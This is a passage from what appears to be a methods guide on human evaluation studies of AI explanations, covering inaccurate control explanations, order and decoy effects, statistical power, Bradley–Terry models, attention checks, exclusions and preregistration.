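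Seeing a false explanation may affect how participants judge later ones. A participant who catches one may check the next ones more carefully, which would make the study better at detecting inaccuracy. Or they may decide that none of the explanations deserves attention and start choosing the shorter one in each pair. A participant who believes the false explanation may carry the wrong idea about the lender into later pairs. There seems to be little direct evidence on how often any of this happens in studies of counterfactuals.

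A random order makes the problem hard to measure. In the design above, 20 of each participant's 30 pairs include the control, so participants would choose between A and B an average of only about 0.5 times before seeing their first false explanation. There would be almost no unaffected choices to compare with the rest.

Telling participants at the start that some explanations may be wrong should make them less surprised when they first find one. The warning doesn't stop them from learning or help with a different problem that affects rating scales.

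People tend to spread their ratings over the whole scale, whatever the quality of the items. *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech* (2023) cites a study in which listeners rated three speech synthesisers from a 2013 contest alongside four modern ones. The old systems' ratings dropped by a full point, although their ranking stayed the same. A very bad item should instead raise the ratings of the items around it. According to *In the real world, people prefer their last whisky when tasting options*, people rate the same song higher on a playlist of bad songs than on one of great songs.

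Suppose people rate A's explanations 5 out of 7 and B's 4 when they see only those two. If an absurd control is added and takes up the bottom of the scale, they might give A 6 and B 5.6. Both ratings have risen, and the difference between them has shrunk from 1 point to 0.4. A researcher who compared these ratings with those from a study without a control would think both methods had improved. A false explanation that sounds sensible is less likely to distort the ratings this way, which is another reason to avoid absurd ones. Listening tests that use deliberately degraded anchors can also have this problem.

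### When the control resembles one of the methods

A forced choice avoids the problem of people stretching a rating scale to fit the options they see, but a third option can still change how they choose between the other two. In *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) gave 153 business students choices such as the following one between beers.

| Beer | Price of a six-pack | Quality out of 100 |
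|---|---|---|
| Target | $1.80 | 50 |
| Competitor | $2.60 | 70 |
| Decoy | $1.80 | 40 |

The decoy is worse than the target and no cheaper, so there is no reason to buy it, but it does have a lower price than the competitor. Only about 2% of choices went to decoys, yet adding one raised the target's share by about 9 percentage points on average across six kinds of product. Researchers call this increase the attraction effect.

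A false explanation can likewise be a worse copy of a true one. Suppose method A's explanation is "With savings of £30,000 you would have been approved" and B's is "With no missed payment you would have been approved". If the control is "With savings of £20,000 you would have been approved", it might draw people towards A.

It is uncertain how much this matters, because later researchers often failed to reproduce the effect. *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (2014) reports 91 attempts, of which only 11 produced a reliable effect, fewer than would be expected from studies of that size if the effect were real and general. Meaningful verbal descriptions and pictures both made the effect much smaller. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) argue that the effect may occur only when every quality of a product appears as a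 number, and that it usually disappears when people taste a drink or see a photograph of a hotel room.

The effect hasn't vanished, however. *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making* found it in a large set of British wine purchases, though it was far weaker among people who bought wine often. In *Attraction to similar options*, 38 people chose the target 52% of the time on average, where 50% would mean no effect. Individual shares ranged from 38% to 68%, and a few people reliably avoided the target, which is called the repulsion effect. *Deviations of rational choice* gives the example of someone choosing between a candy bar and an orange. Adding a clementine that is starting to go mouldy may remind them that fruit spoils and make the candy bar more attractive. A false statement about savings might similarly make people doubt the true one.

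Counterfactuals fall between the two kinds of material in these studies, since they are sentences but often contain numbers. A strong attraction effect is also less likely with a false counterfactual. Anyone can see that a quality of 40 is worse than 50, but the false explanation requires less money and looks like the better offer, so only participants who know it is false will see it as a worse copy.

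Participants who don't know that may vote for it, and most of those votes would probably otherwise have gone to the explanation it resembles. Huber and colleagues note that new products usually take most of their sales from similar ones. The figures below are invented and assume that 100 people like A and B equally.

| What is on the page | A | B | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B only | 50 | 50 | – |
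| All three, and some people believe the control | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| All three, nearly everyone rejects the control, and it attracts people to A | 54 | 44 | 2 |
| All three, nearly everyone rejects the control, and it puts people off A | 44 | 54 | 2 |

In the second row, B beats A by 20 votes, although nobody prefers B to A when they are the only two options. The control has split A's support, as a similar candidate can in an election. People are likely to believe a subtle control, so for that kind of control vote splitting is a more serious risk than the attraction effect.

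### Keeping the control away from the main comparison

| Remedy | What it prevents | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Show two explanations at a time instead of three | Split votes, and most of any attraction or repulsion | Participants make more choices, and earlier pairs can still affect later ones |
| Make half the controls from A's explanations and half from B's | An advantage or disadvantage for one method only | The effects are still there and add noise |
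| Put all the pairs with a control last | Any effect of the control on A against B | Participants have had more practice by the time they judge the control |
| Give the control to a separate group | Any effect of the control on A against B | The study needs more people, and can't show whether those who notice errors also prefer A |

Showing pairs takes little effort and should be the default. A menu of three is worth the extra effort only if real users would see several explanations at once.

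Putting the control last keeps it from influencing the main comparison, but makes it weaker evidence that participants could recognize false explanations during that comparison. Participants who reject false explanations at the end of the study may have learned to do so along the way. If they could not yet do this when choosing between A and B, a tie between the two methods would be hard to interpret.

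Separate groups avoid this, and they may also reveal effects that repeated choices hide. Two weeks after the first session, Huber's team asked 93 of the students to choose again without the decoys. The target's share fell by only 3 points, compared with a 9-point difference between separate groups. Huber and colleagues attributed the smaller difference to students repeating their earlier choices.

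For most studies, a good compromise is to divide the pairs into two blocks, one with A against B and one with the control. Half the participants start with the first block and half with the second. The first group compares A and B before the control can influence them, and the second shows whether untrained participants can detect inaccuracy. Comparing the two groups' choices between A and B shows whether the control changed their preferences. With 200 people in each group making one such choice each, a difference of less than about 10 percentage points could be chance. A study too small to divide should put the control last. If participants rate explanations instead of choosing, the researchers should collect the ratings of A and B before anyone sees the control.

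### A study with a fixed order

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) shows what researchers lose by not shuffling. A BDI (belief-desire-intention) agent is a program that chooses actions using stored beliefs, goals and plans. The study used two imaginary agents, a robot making pancakes and a search-and-rescue drone, with three scenarios each. For every scenario, 104 people compared a full explanation with a contrastive one, which kept only the reasons for choosing this action over an alternative. For example, when the robot mixed batter by hand, the full explanation was that it wanted to make pancake mix, wanted to make pancakes and had no mixer. The contrastive explanation was only that it had no mixer.

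The paper calls the full explanation "explanation 1" and the contrastive one "explanation 2". The questionnaire in the appendix uses these numbers in its questions and shows the full explanation above the contrastive one. The only randomiser in the survey outline assigned people to groups, so everyone saw the full explanation on top. The answers followed the same order, from strongly preferring explanation 1 to strongly preferring explanation 2.

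People preferred the contrastive explanation in scenarios 1 and 2 and the full one in scenarios 3 and 4, with no significant difference in scenarios 5 and 6. A constant bias towards one position can't explain preferences in both directions, so the content must have mattered in at least some scenarios. But a bias towards the top would have strengthened the results for scenarios 3 and 4 and weakened those for 1 and 2, and a bias towards the bottom would have done the opposite. Either bias could have hidden a preference in scenarios 5 and 6.

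The scenarios also came in a fixed order, with the pancake robot first, so the weaker preferences at the end could reflect tiredness or something about those scenarios. For instance, the full explanations in the last two scenarios referred to guiding a rescuer, although the drone had accepted a request to deliver supplies. The study had no deliberately inaccurate control, but this mismatch looks like an accidental error, and some participants may have noticed it.

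Winikoff protected the other measures by asking about preferences late in the survey. Participants had already rated their trust in the agents after seeing full explanations, contrastive ones or none, depending on their group, so nobody's ratings came from comparing the two kinds. But when they stated a preference, about a third had already read the full explanations of the same scenarios, and another third had read the contrastive ones. The groups were nearly equal in size, which should roughly balance any liking for the familiar version, but the paper reports preferences only for all participants combined.

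The study could have shown half the participants the contrastive explanation on top without adding participants. With 52 people in each half, a position effect of roughly 10 points or more would probably have been visible in a single scenario.

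## Sample size, analysis and exclusions

In each of two hypothetical studies, 100 people make three choices: method A's explanation or method B's, A's or the inaccurate control, and B's or the control. In both studies, A beats B by 62 to 38. If people had no preference, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 2% of the time (p ≈ 0.02), below the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The studies differ only in how often people chose the control. The brackets give 95% intervals, which are roughly the range of true preferences that fits each result.

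| Comparison | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 62–38 (52% to 72%) | 62–38 (52% to 72%) |
| A against control | 55–45 (45% to 65%) | 88–12 (80% to 94%) |
| B against control | 44–56 (34% to 54%) | 82–18 (73% to 89%) |

In the first study, A's lead over the control could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.37), so the researchers can't attribute A's win over B to accuracy. They also can't rule out that accuracy played a part, because the interval runs from a slight preference for the false explanation to a fairly clear preference for A's. The study was too small to give a narrower interval.

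In the second study, both methods beat the control by about 85 to 15. If the control was well matched, participants noticed that it was false and took that into account. If both methods' statements were true, A's lead over B still needs another explanation, as the earlier table of result patterns showed.

Making three comparisons also raises the probability that at least one will appear significant by chance. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of three kinds of chatbot apology, therefore divided the 5% threshold by three, a Bonferroni correction. A's win over B would narrowly miss the resulting threshold of 1.7%. Researchers can avoid the correction by naming A against B as the main comparison in advance and using the other two to check the study. Requiring both methods to beat the control needs no correction, because adding a requirement makes passing by chance less likely.

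### How many choices a study needs

A study's power is its chance of finding a significant result when a preference of a given size really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. The table gives the approximate number of independent choices needed for 80% power when testing against an even split at the 5% significance level. The last column applies to the control, on the assumption that everyone who doesn't recognise the false explanation guesses.

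| True preference | Choices needed | Participants who recognise the false explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 783 | 10% |
| 60% | 194 | 20% |
| 65% | 85 | 30% |
| 70% | 47 | 40% |
| 75% | 29 | 50% |

A study therefore needs very few participants if half of them recognise the control, but nearly 200 if only a fifth do. The first imaginary study had 100, so if 60% of people truly preferred A's explanation to the control, it would fail to detect that preference more than half the time.

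Significant results from small studies also exaggerate the effect. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) give the example of a system that 65% of people prefer. A sample of 100 detects the preference over 80% of the time, and a sample of 25 only about 30% of the time. With 25 people, a result in favour of the better system is significant only if at least 18 of them (72%) prefer it, so any such result overstates the true preference by at least seven points.

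A study needs many more people when the baseline is another group instead of an even split. Detecting the difference in the earlier example, between 58% of outsiders and 70% of participants, takes about 250 people in each group if each person makes one choice.

Published studies of computer-written text suggest that researchers often recruit too few people. Card and colleagues reviewed 117 comparisons from 41 papers presented at a 2019 conference. In the most common design, three people rated each of about 100 items. Under typical conditions, this design could reliably detect only large differences. *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT* (2022) found signs of the same problem in machine translation.

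After a disappointing result, researchers sometimes calculate the study's power from that result. Card and colleagues advise against this. The interval is more useful because it shows which preferences the study has ruled out.

### When one person makes many choices

If 50 people each judge 20 pairs, their 1,000 choices are not independent. In an extreme case, 30 people always choose A and the other 20 always choose B. A then wins by 600 to 400, and a test that treated every choice as independent would give a p-value below one in a billion. But the study has only found that 30 people prefer A and 20 prefer B, which could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.2).

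The standard solution is mixed-effects logistic regression. It works with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of choosing A divided by the chance of choosing B. An even split has log-odds of 0, and 62% has log-odds of about 0.49. For each choice, the model adds up four terms:

log-odds of choosing A = overall preference + person + case + position

The researchers want to estimate the overall preference. The person term allows one participant to like A more than another does, and the case term allows A to do better on some loan applications than on others. The model estimates how much people and cases vary, and widens the interval for the overall preference accordingly. The position term changes sign depending on whether A is on the left or the right, and accounts for any bias towards one side.

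*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) used a model of this type, with terms for participant and task, to estimate what made people change their answer when an AI disagreed with them. Participants predicted whether university students would drop out, saw the AI's suggestion, and could then change their answer.

The case term matters because researchers usually want to draw conclusions about more than the cases they showed. A study with 300 people and three loan applications provides plenty of information about people but very little about applications. The person term normally assumes that most people are near the average, so it fits poorly when some participants have learned the lender's rule and the rest are guessing.

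Researchers can find the sample size for a model like this by simulation, as Card and colleagues recommend, because no simple formula gives it. They generate artificial choices under stated assumptions, such as an average preference of 60% and a set amount of variation between people and cases. They then run the planned analysis on the artificial data and repeat the whole process thousands of times. The power is the share of runs in which the preference is significant and in the right direction. Simulating 50 people with 20 pairs each, then 200 people with 5 pairs each, shows which design gives more power from the same 1,000 choices.

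### Putting the methods and the control on one scale

The Bradley–Terry model combines all the comparisons. It gives each item a score, and the chance that item i beats item j is

e^(score of i) / (e^(score of i) + e^(score of j))

As *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) explains, only the differences between scores matter, so researchers have to fix one point on the scale. Setting the control's score to 0 is convenient because every other score then shows how far a method is above or below the deliberately inaccurate explanation. These are the scores for the two imaginary studies.

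| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.22 (−0.10 to 0.54) | 2.00 (1.55 to 2.44) |
| B | −0.26 (−0.58 to 0.06) | 1.51 (1.09 to 1.93) |
| Control | 0 | 0 |

The gap between A and B is just under 0.5 in both studies. Neither method scores clearly above the control in the first study, but both score far above it in the second. The intervals treat all 300 choices as independent, but each person made three, so a careful analysis would recalculate the scores many times from random resamples of whole participants.

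*Concept Induction using LLMs* (Barua, Widmer and Hitzler, 2024) used this model to compare three ways of describing what distinguishes one group of photographs from another. Each explanation was a list of seven concepts produced by people, GPT-4 or an older system called ECII. The analysis included 265 participants, who each made 45 forced choices.

| Comparison | Choices | Winner's share | Share predicted by one scale |
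|---|---|---|---|
| People against ECII | 3,282–693 | 83% | 81% |
| People against GPT-4 | 2,762–1,213 | 69% | 71% |
| GPT-4 against ECII | 2,514–1,461 | 63% | 64% |

The last column comes from fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the totals. It matches the real shares to within a little over one percentage point, so a single scale describes these choices well. But if people preferred A to B, B to the control and the control to A, no set of scores could reproduce those preferences, so researchers should publish the raw counts as well.

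Barua and colleagues used ECII as the reference point in their analysis. ECII was the weakest of three real methods rather than a deliberately inaccurate control, so the scores measure how much better the other two did than ECII, but not whether participants would have rejected a false explanation.

Researchers can extend the model with terms for other influences. *DSArena* (2026), which ranks AI systems by people's choices between data analyses, adds a term for position and others for features of the reports. A study of counterfactuals could add terms for length and the number of changes. Researchers can also place items other than methods on the scale. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* scored individual features by how willing people were to change them. Such scores could help to show whether a control lost because it was false or because it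 suggested an unpleasant change.

Allowing participants to answer "no preference" requires a version of the model that handles ties. *Discrete Subgraph Sampling for Interpretable Graph based Visual Question Answering* (2024) collected 1,080 comparisons of explanations, found many ties, and counted each tie as one sixth of an ordinary choice. A different weight could change the scores, so researchers should choose the weight before they see the data.

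### When a tie means that two methods are equal

If A beats B by 52 to 48, the difference is nowhere near significant, but the methods may still not be equally popular. The interval runs from about 42% to 62%, so a substantial preference for either is possible. To conclude that two methods are about equal, researchers need an equivalence test. They first decide how small a preference would be too small to matter, for example anything between 45% and 55%. They then check whether the 90% interval lies entirely within that range. (A 90% interval is correct here because the test makes two one-sided comparisons at the 5% level, one for each end of the range.)

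With 1,000 independent choices split 510 to 490, the 90% interval runs from about 48% to 54%, so the methods pass the equivalence test. Equivalence tests need large samples. If people truly have no preference, 80% power requires about 215 choices for an equivalence range of 40% to 60%, and about 860 for a range of 45% to 55%.

The same test applies to the control. In the first imaginary study, the 55 to 45 split doesn't show that participants couldn't tell A's explanation from a false one, because its 90% interval reaches 63%.

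A related mistake is to compare two methods by checking whether each beat the control significantly. If A beats the control by 61 to 39 (p ≈ 0.04) and B beats it by 59 to 41 (p ≈ 0.09), only A's result is significant, yet the two results are almost identical. To claim that A did better than B, researchers have to test the difference between the two methods.

### Excluding people who prefer the false explanation

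Excluding everyone who chooses the false explanation would remove participants who read it carefully and believed it, along with some who clicked at random. Listening tests use a similar rule, excluding people who give the deliberately degraded recordings high scores. Suppose that, of 100 participants, 50 recognise that the control is false and reject it, 30 read it carefully and believe it, and 20 click at random. If the random clicks split evenly, the true explanation gets 50 + 10 = 60 votes and the false one gets 30 + 10 = 40.

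If the researchers exclude the 40 people who chose the false explanation, they remove half of the 20 who clicked at random and everyone who believed the explanation. The remaining 60 all chose the true explanation, but only because the researchers dropped everyone who didn't. If a separate attention check removes the 20 random clickers instead, 80 people remain, and 50 of them (about 63%) chose the true explanation. The other 30 show that a false explanation can convince attentive people, which is an important finding.

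Giving each person several control pairs doesn't solve this, because choices that decide who stays in the study can't also be evidence of how well people did. If everyone judges ten pairs by guessing, about 38% of people will get at least six right. Researchers who kept only those people would find that they chose the true explanation 66% of the time, even though nobody could tell it from the inaccurate one.

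In *Can Machine Translation Systems be Evaluated by the Crowd Alone?*, Graham, Baldwin and colleagues developed a more careful form of screening. Online workers rated translations from 0 to 100, in batches of 100. Each batch contained ten translations that the researchers had damaged, along with the undamaged versions, and ten exact repeats. When the workers were judging meaning, for example, the researchers deleted four words from a sentence of 9 to 15 words. A reliable worker should score the damaged versions lower than the undamaged ones, and by a larger margin than the worker's scores vary between exact repeats. The test compares each worker's scores only with their own, so it doesn't penalise strict or generous workers.

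| Task | Workers who passed |
|---|---|
| Spanish to English, fluency | 54 of 102 |
| Spanish to English, meaning | 94 of 319 |
| English to Spanish, fluency | 22 of 37 |
| English to Spanish, meaning | 21 of 45 |

Graham and colleagues paid many of the workers who failed, because people can act in good faith and still lack the reading skills or consistency to pass. The remaining ratings produced a ranking of the translation systems similar to the official one and distinguished more of the systems. But the official evaluation had asked people to rank translations rather than rate them, so the screening may not explain the improvement.

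Testing each participant individually would be strict in a study of explanations. With 20 control pairs, a participant has to get 15 right to do significantly better than guessing, even in a one-sided test. Someone who chooses the true explanation 70% of the time on average would fail this test more often than not.

### Checking attention separately

It is better to keep the control for measurement and screen participants with separate items. Barua and colleagues did this with five extra questions, each pairing a human explanation with a list of random words, and excluded the 35 people who failed more than one. In the loan study, the earlier statement about two missed payments would also work as a screening item.

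A higher pass mark excludes more careless participants, but also more careful ones. The last column assumes that a careful participant has a 95% chance of answering each item correctly.

| Rule | Random clickers who pass | Careful people who pass |
|---|---|---|
| Two items, both right | 25% | 90% |
| Five items, at least four right | 19% | 98% |
| Five items, all right | 3% | 77% |

In *KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!*, Jang, Majumder and colleagues (2023) first asked workers whether explanations justified an AI's answers, but many workers ticked "yes" almost every time. The researchers then included two trusted examples in each batch of ten, one where the right answer was clearly "yes" and one where it was clearly "no", so that anyone who always answered "yes" would fail. They discarded every batch with a wrong answer to either example, and repeated the process until they were rejecting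 fewer than 15% of batches.

Agreement between workers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.35 to 0.46 on one dataset and from 0.06 to 0.34 on the other. The large increase on the second dataset suggests that the first set of answers there was mostly noise. Higher agreement doesn't prove the workers were right, since people can agree on a plausible falsehood.

Checks based on inconsistent answers are weaker than they seem. In *Ask to Know More*, Dai, Hsu and colleagues (2022) asked people to choose the best and worst of three explanations of why a claim was false. In 217 responses to the first survey and 594 to the second, participants chose the same explanation as both best and worst. The researchers excluded these, leaving 988 and 965 responses to analyse.

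Someone who clicks at random will name the same explanation twice only a third of the time, so this rule misses most random answers. It can also remove genuine answers, such as those of a participant who overlooked the word "worst" and chose their favourite twice. Both questions listed the explanations in the same order, so the rule would also have excluded people who clicked the same spot twice, and their answers look the same as those of people who misread the question.

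The second survey accidentally included something close to an inaccurate control. It compared counterfactual explanations with two kinds of summary, and the researchers had judged about 30% of the counterfactuals faulty, mostly because they failed to refute the claim properly. Participants chose the counterfactual as best in 44% of all 965 responses, and also in 44% of the 683 responses where the counterfactual wasn't faulty. They must therefore have chosen faulty counterfactuals about as often as sound ones. Dai and colleagues interpret this as evidence that counterfactuals are robust to errors. It could equally mean that participants didn't notice the errors, even though accuracy was the main reason they gave for their choices. This is only a rough comparison, because the faulty and sound explanations were about different claims.

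An attention check can also be too hard. Spillner and colleagues used an ordinary attention question, which 8.7% of participants failed. They also hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer inside one of the AI's explanations, and 87% of those who had passed the first check failed this one. Yet participants overall did the task about as well as people in an earlier laboratory study. The AI had agreed with everyone's first answer on that item, so they had little reason to read its explanation.

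Excluding fast answers would not have helped Spillner and colleagues. Final answers that took under two seconds were right 75% of the time, compared with 67% for those that took over 20 seconds. Speed is more informative in a forced choice between explanations, because the task requires reading them, and nobody can read two sentences in one second. A minimum time based on reading speed is reasonable, but it should be low.

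*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) excluded people who couldn't answer practice questions, which it acknowledges may have inflated its accuracy figures. In a study with an inaccurate control, researchers can require people to understand the instructions, but practice questions about the lender's rule would remove the people most likely to believe a false explanation.

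### What to preregister and report

Preregistering a study means publishing its plan before collecting the data, so that readers can see which decisions were made beforehand. A plan for the loan study might include the following.

| Decision | Example |
|---|---|
| Main comparison | A against B, at the 5% level |
| Sample size | 250 people who pass the attention items, with no look at the results before then |
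| Analysis | Mixed-effects model with terms for person, case and position |
| Pass mark on the control | Participants choose the true explanation at least 65% of the time, and significantly more often than outsiders do |
| If the study misses that mark | Report A against B as a preference only, and conclude nothing from a tie |
| Range that counts as equal | 40% to 60% |
| Exclusions | Anyone who fails two or more of the five attention items |
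| Faulty items | Drop any control that turns out to be true, and say how many there were |

The pass mark on the control applies to the whole study, not to individual participants. It needs a minimum effect size as well as a significance test, because an effect that hardly matters can be significant in a large study. With 2,000 independent choices, a split of 53% to 47% is significant, but it could mean that only 6% of people recognised the false explanation and the rest guessed. Without a pass mark set in advance, researchers who like the result of A against B may decide that 53% is good enough.

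*Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022) is a good model for handling exclusions. Following a preregistered plan, the researchers automatically excluded people who, for example, skipped a video or failed a comprehension question twice, and recruited replacements until they reached the planned number. Two people then independently marked the written answers, and the researchers excluded 14% of participants in the first study and 20% in the second for copied answers or serious misunderstandings. They reported the counts for each stage.

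The plan should also cover when attention checks appear, whether people who fail them are paid, and whether control questions are reused. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) placed three hidden checks in the last two thirds of the session to catch people whose attention had faded, and paid everyone in full, including the 12 of 76 who failed. Xing, Baldwin and Lau (2024), in *Evaluating Evidence Attribution in Generated Fact Checking Explanations*, replaced the pilots' control questions with new ones for the main study so that returning workers couldn't rely on remembered answers.

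Researchers should report the main result and the control result with and without exclusions. If A beats B by 62 to 38 among all participants and by 55 to 33 among those who passed the attention items, the exclusions made little difference. If the preference appears only after exclusions, readers need to know how many people the researchers removed, and why.

The reported numbers of participants and responses should also be consistent. Barua and colleagues recruited 300 people, but their counts of people by number of failed checks total 310. In Dai and colleagues' second survey, 625 people judged five claims each. The exclusions described in the paper should have left at least 1,690 responses, but the analysis used 965.
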